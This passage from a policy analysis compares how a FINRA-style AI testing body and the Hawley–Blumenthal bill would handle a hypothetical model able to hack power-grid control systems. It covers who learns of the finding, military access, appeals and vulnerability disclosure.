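| Stronger CAISI | Fairly strong | Moderate, since the White House controls it | Only if Congress requires it | Not without more cleared staff or the NSA's help |
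| Statutory security review agency | Depends on its protections against capture | Depends on where Congress puts it | Depends on the statute | Depends on the statute |

### One dangerous skill under two designs

Suppose a company plans to release a model in three weeks. Testers find that it can break into the control systems of electricity networks without human help, by exploiting unreported software flaws. The company could train the skill away or add safeguards, and the software's makers could fix the flaws if someone told them. The military would rather keep both the skill and the flaws, because a rival country's power grid runs on the same software.

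Once passing the FINRA-style body's tests became compulsory, its testers, the company and any national laboratory that had helped would know what a test found. The weapons laboratories are among the most likely helpers for a test like this, so the military would probably hear quickly. If the government then classified the finding, board members without clearances could not read the evidence for a decision they were responsible for.

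The body would decide whether the model passed, and the military would have no vote. But the military could ask the company for a private copy that still has the skill. Hassabis would require a model to pass before deployment "in the US market" but does not say whether that covers a sale to the armed forces.

If the rules followed FINRA's, the company could appeal a failing grade to an internal panel, then to the SEC, and then to a federal appeals court. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision, so a private AI body might also need the SEC's approval before keeping a model off the market. The Pentagon would have no formal appeal, though the president could pressure the SEC's commissioners. The electricity companies could not appeal either, and might never learn of the grade.

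Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Secretary and the department's testers would learn about the skill, and the company would get a formal report. Congress might learn the general lesson from the Secretary's yearly update. Nothing in the bill would stop the Secretary from telling the Defense Department, the customer for the Energy Department's warheads.

The company would then decide whether to release the model. The Secretary could recommend that it wait, but the government would have to use some other law to force a delay, as it did in June. The military would have a stronger position than under the FINRA-style body, because the Energy Department might already hold the weights. The bill limits the department's requests to what the testing program needs, but it does not forbid the department from passing the weights on. The company could challenge a fine in court, but there would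 be no ruling on the model itself to challenge.

The flaws in the software would follow a separate path. The government decides whether to disclose a newly found flaw or keep it secret through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules it published in 2017. The NSA runs the secretariat, but civilian departments such as Commerce and the Treasury also help decide. Energy Department testers would normally have to submit the flaws to that process, where the military could argue for keeping them secret. Testers at a private standards body could warn the software's makers the same day, unless the government had classified the finding.
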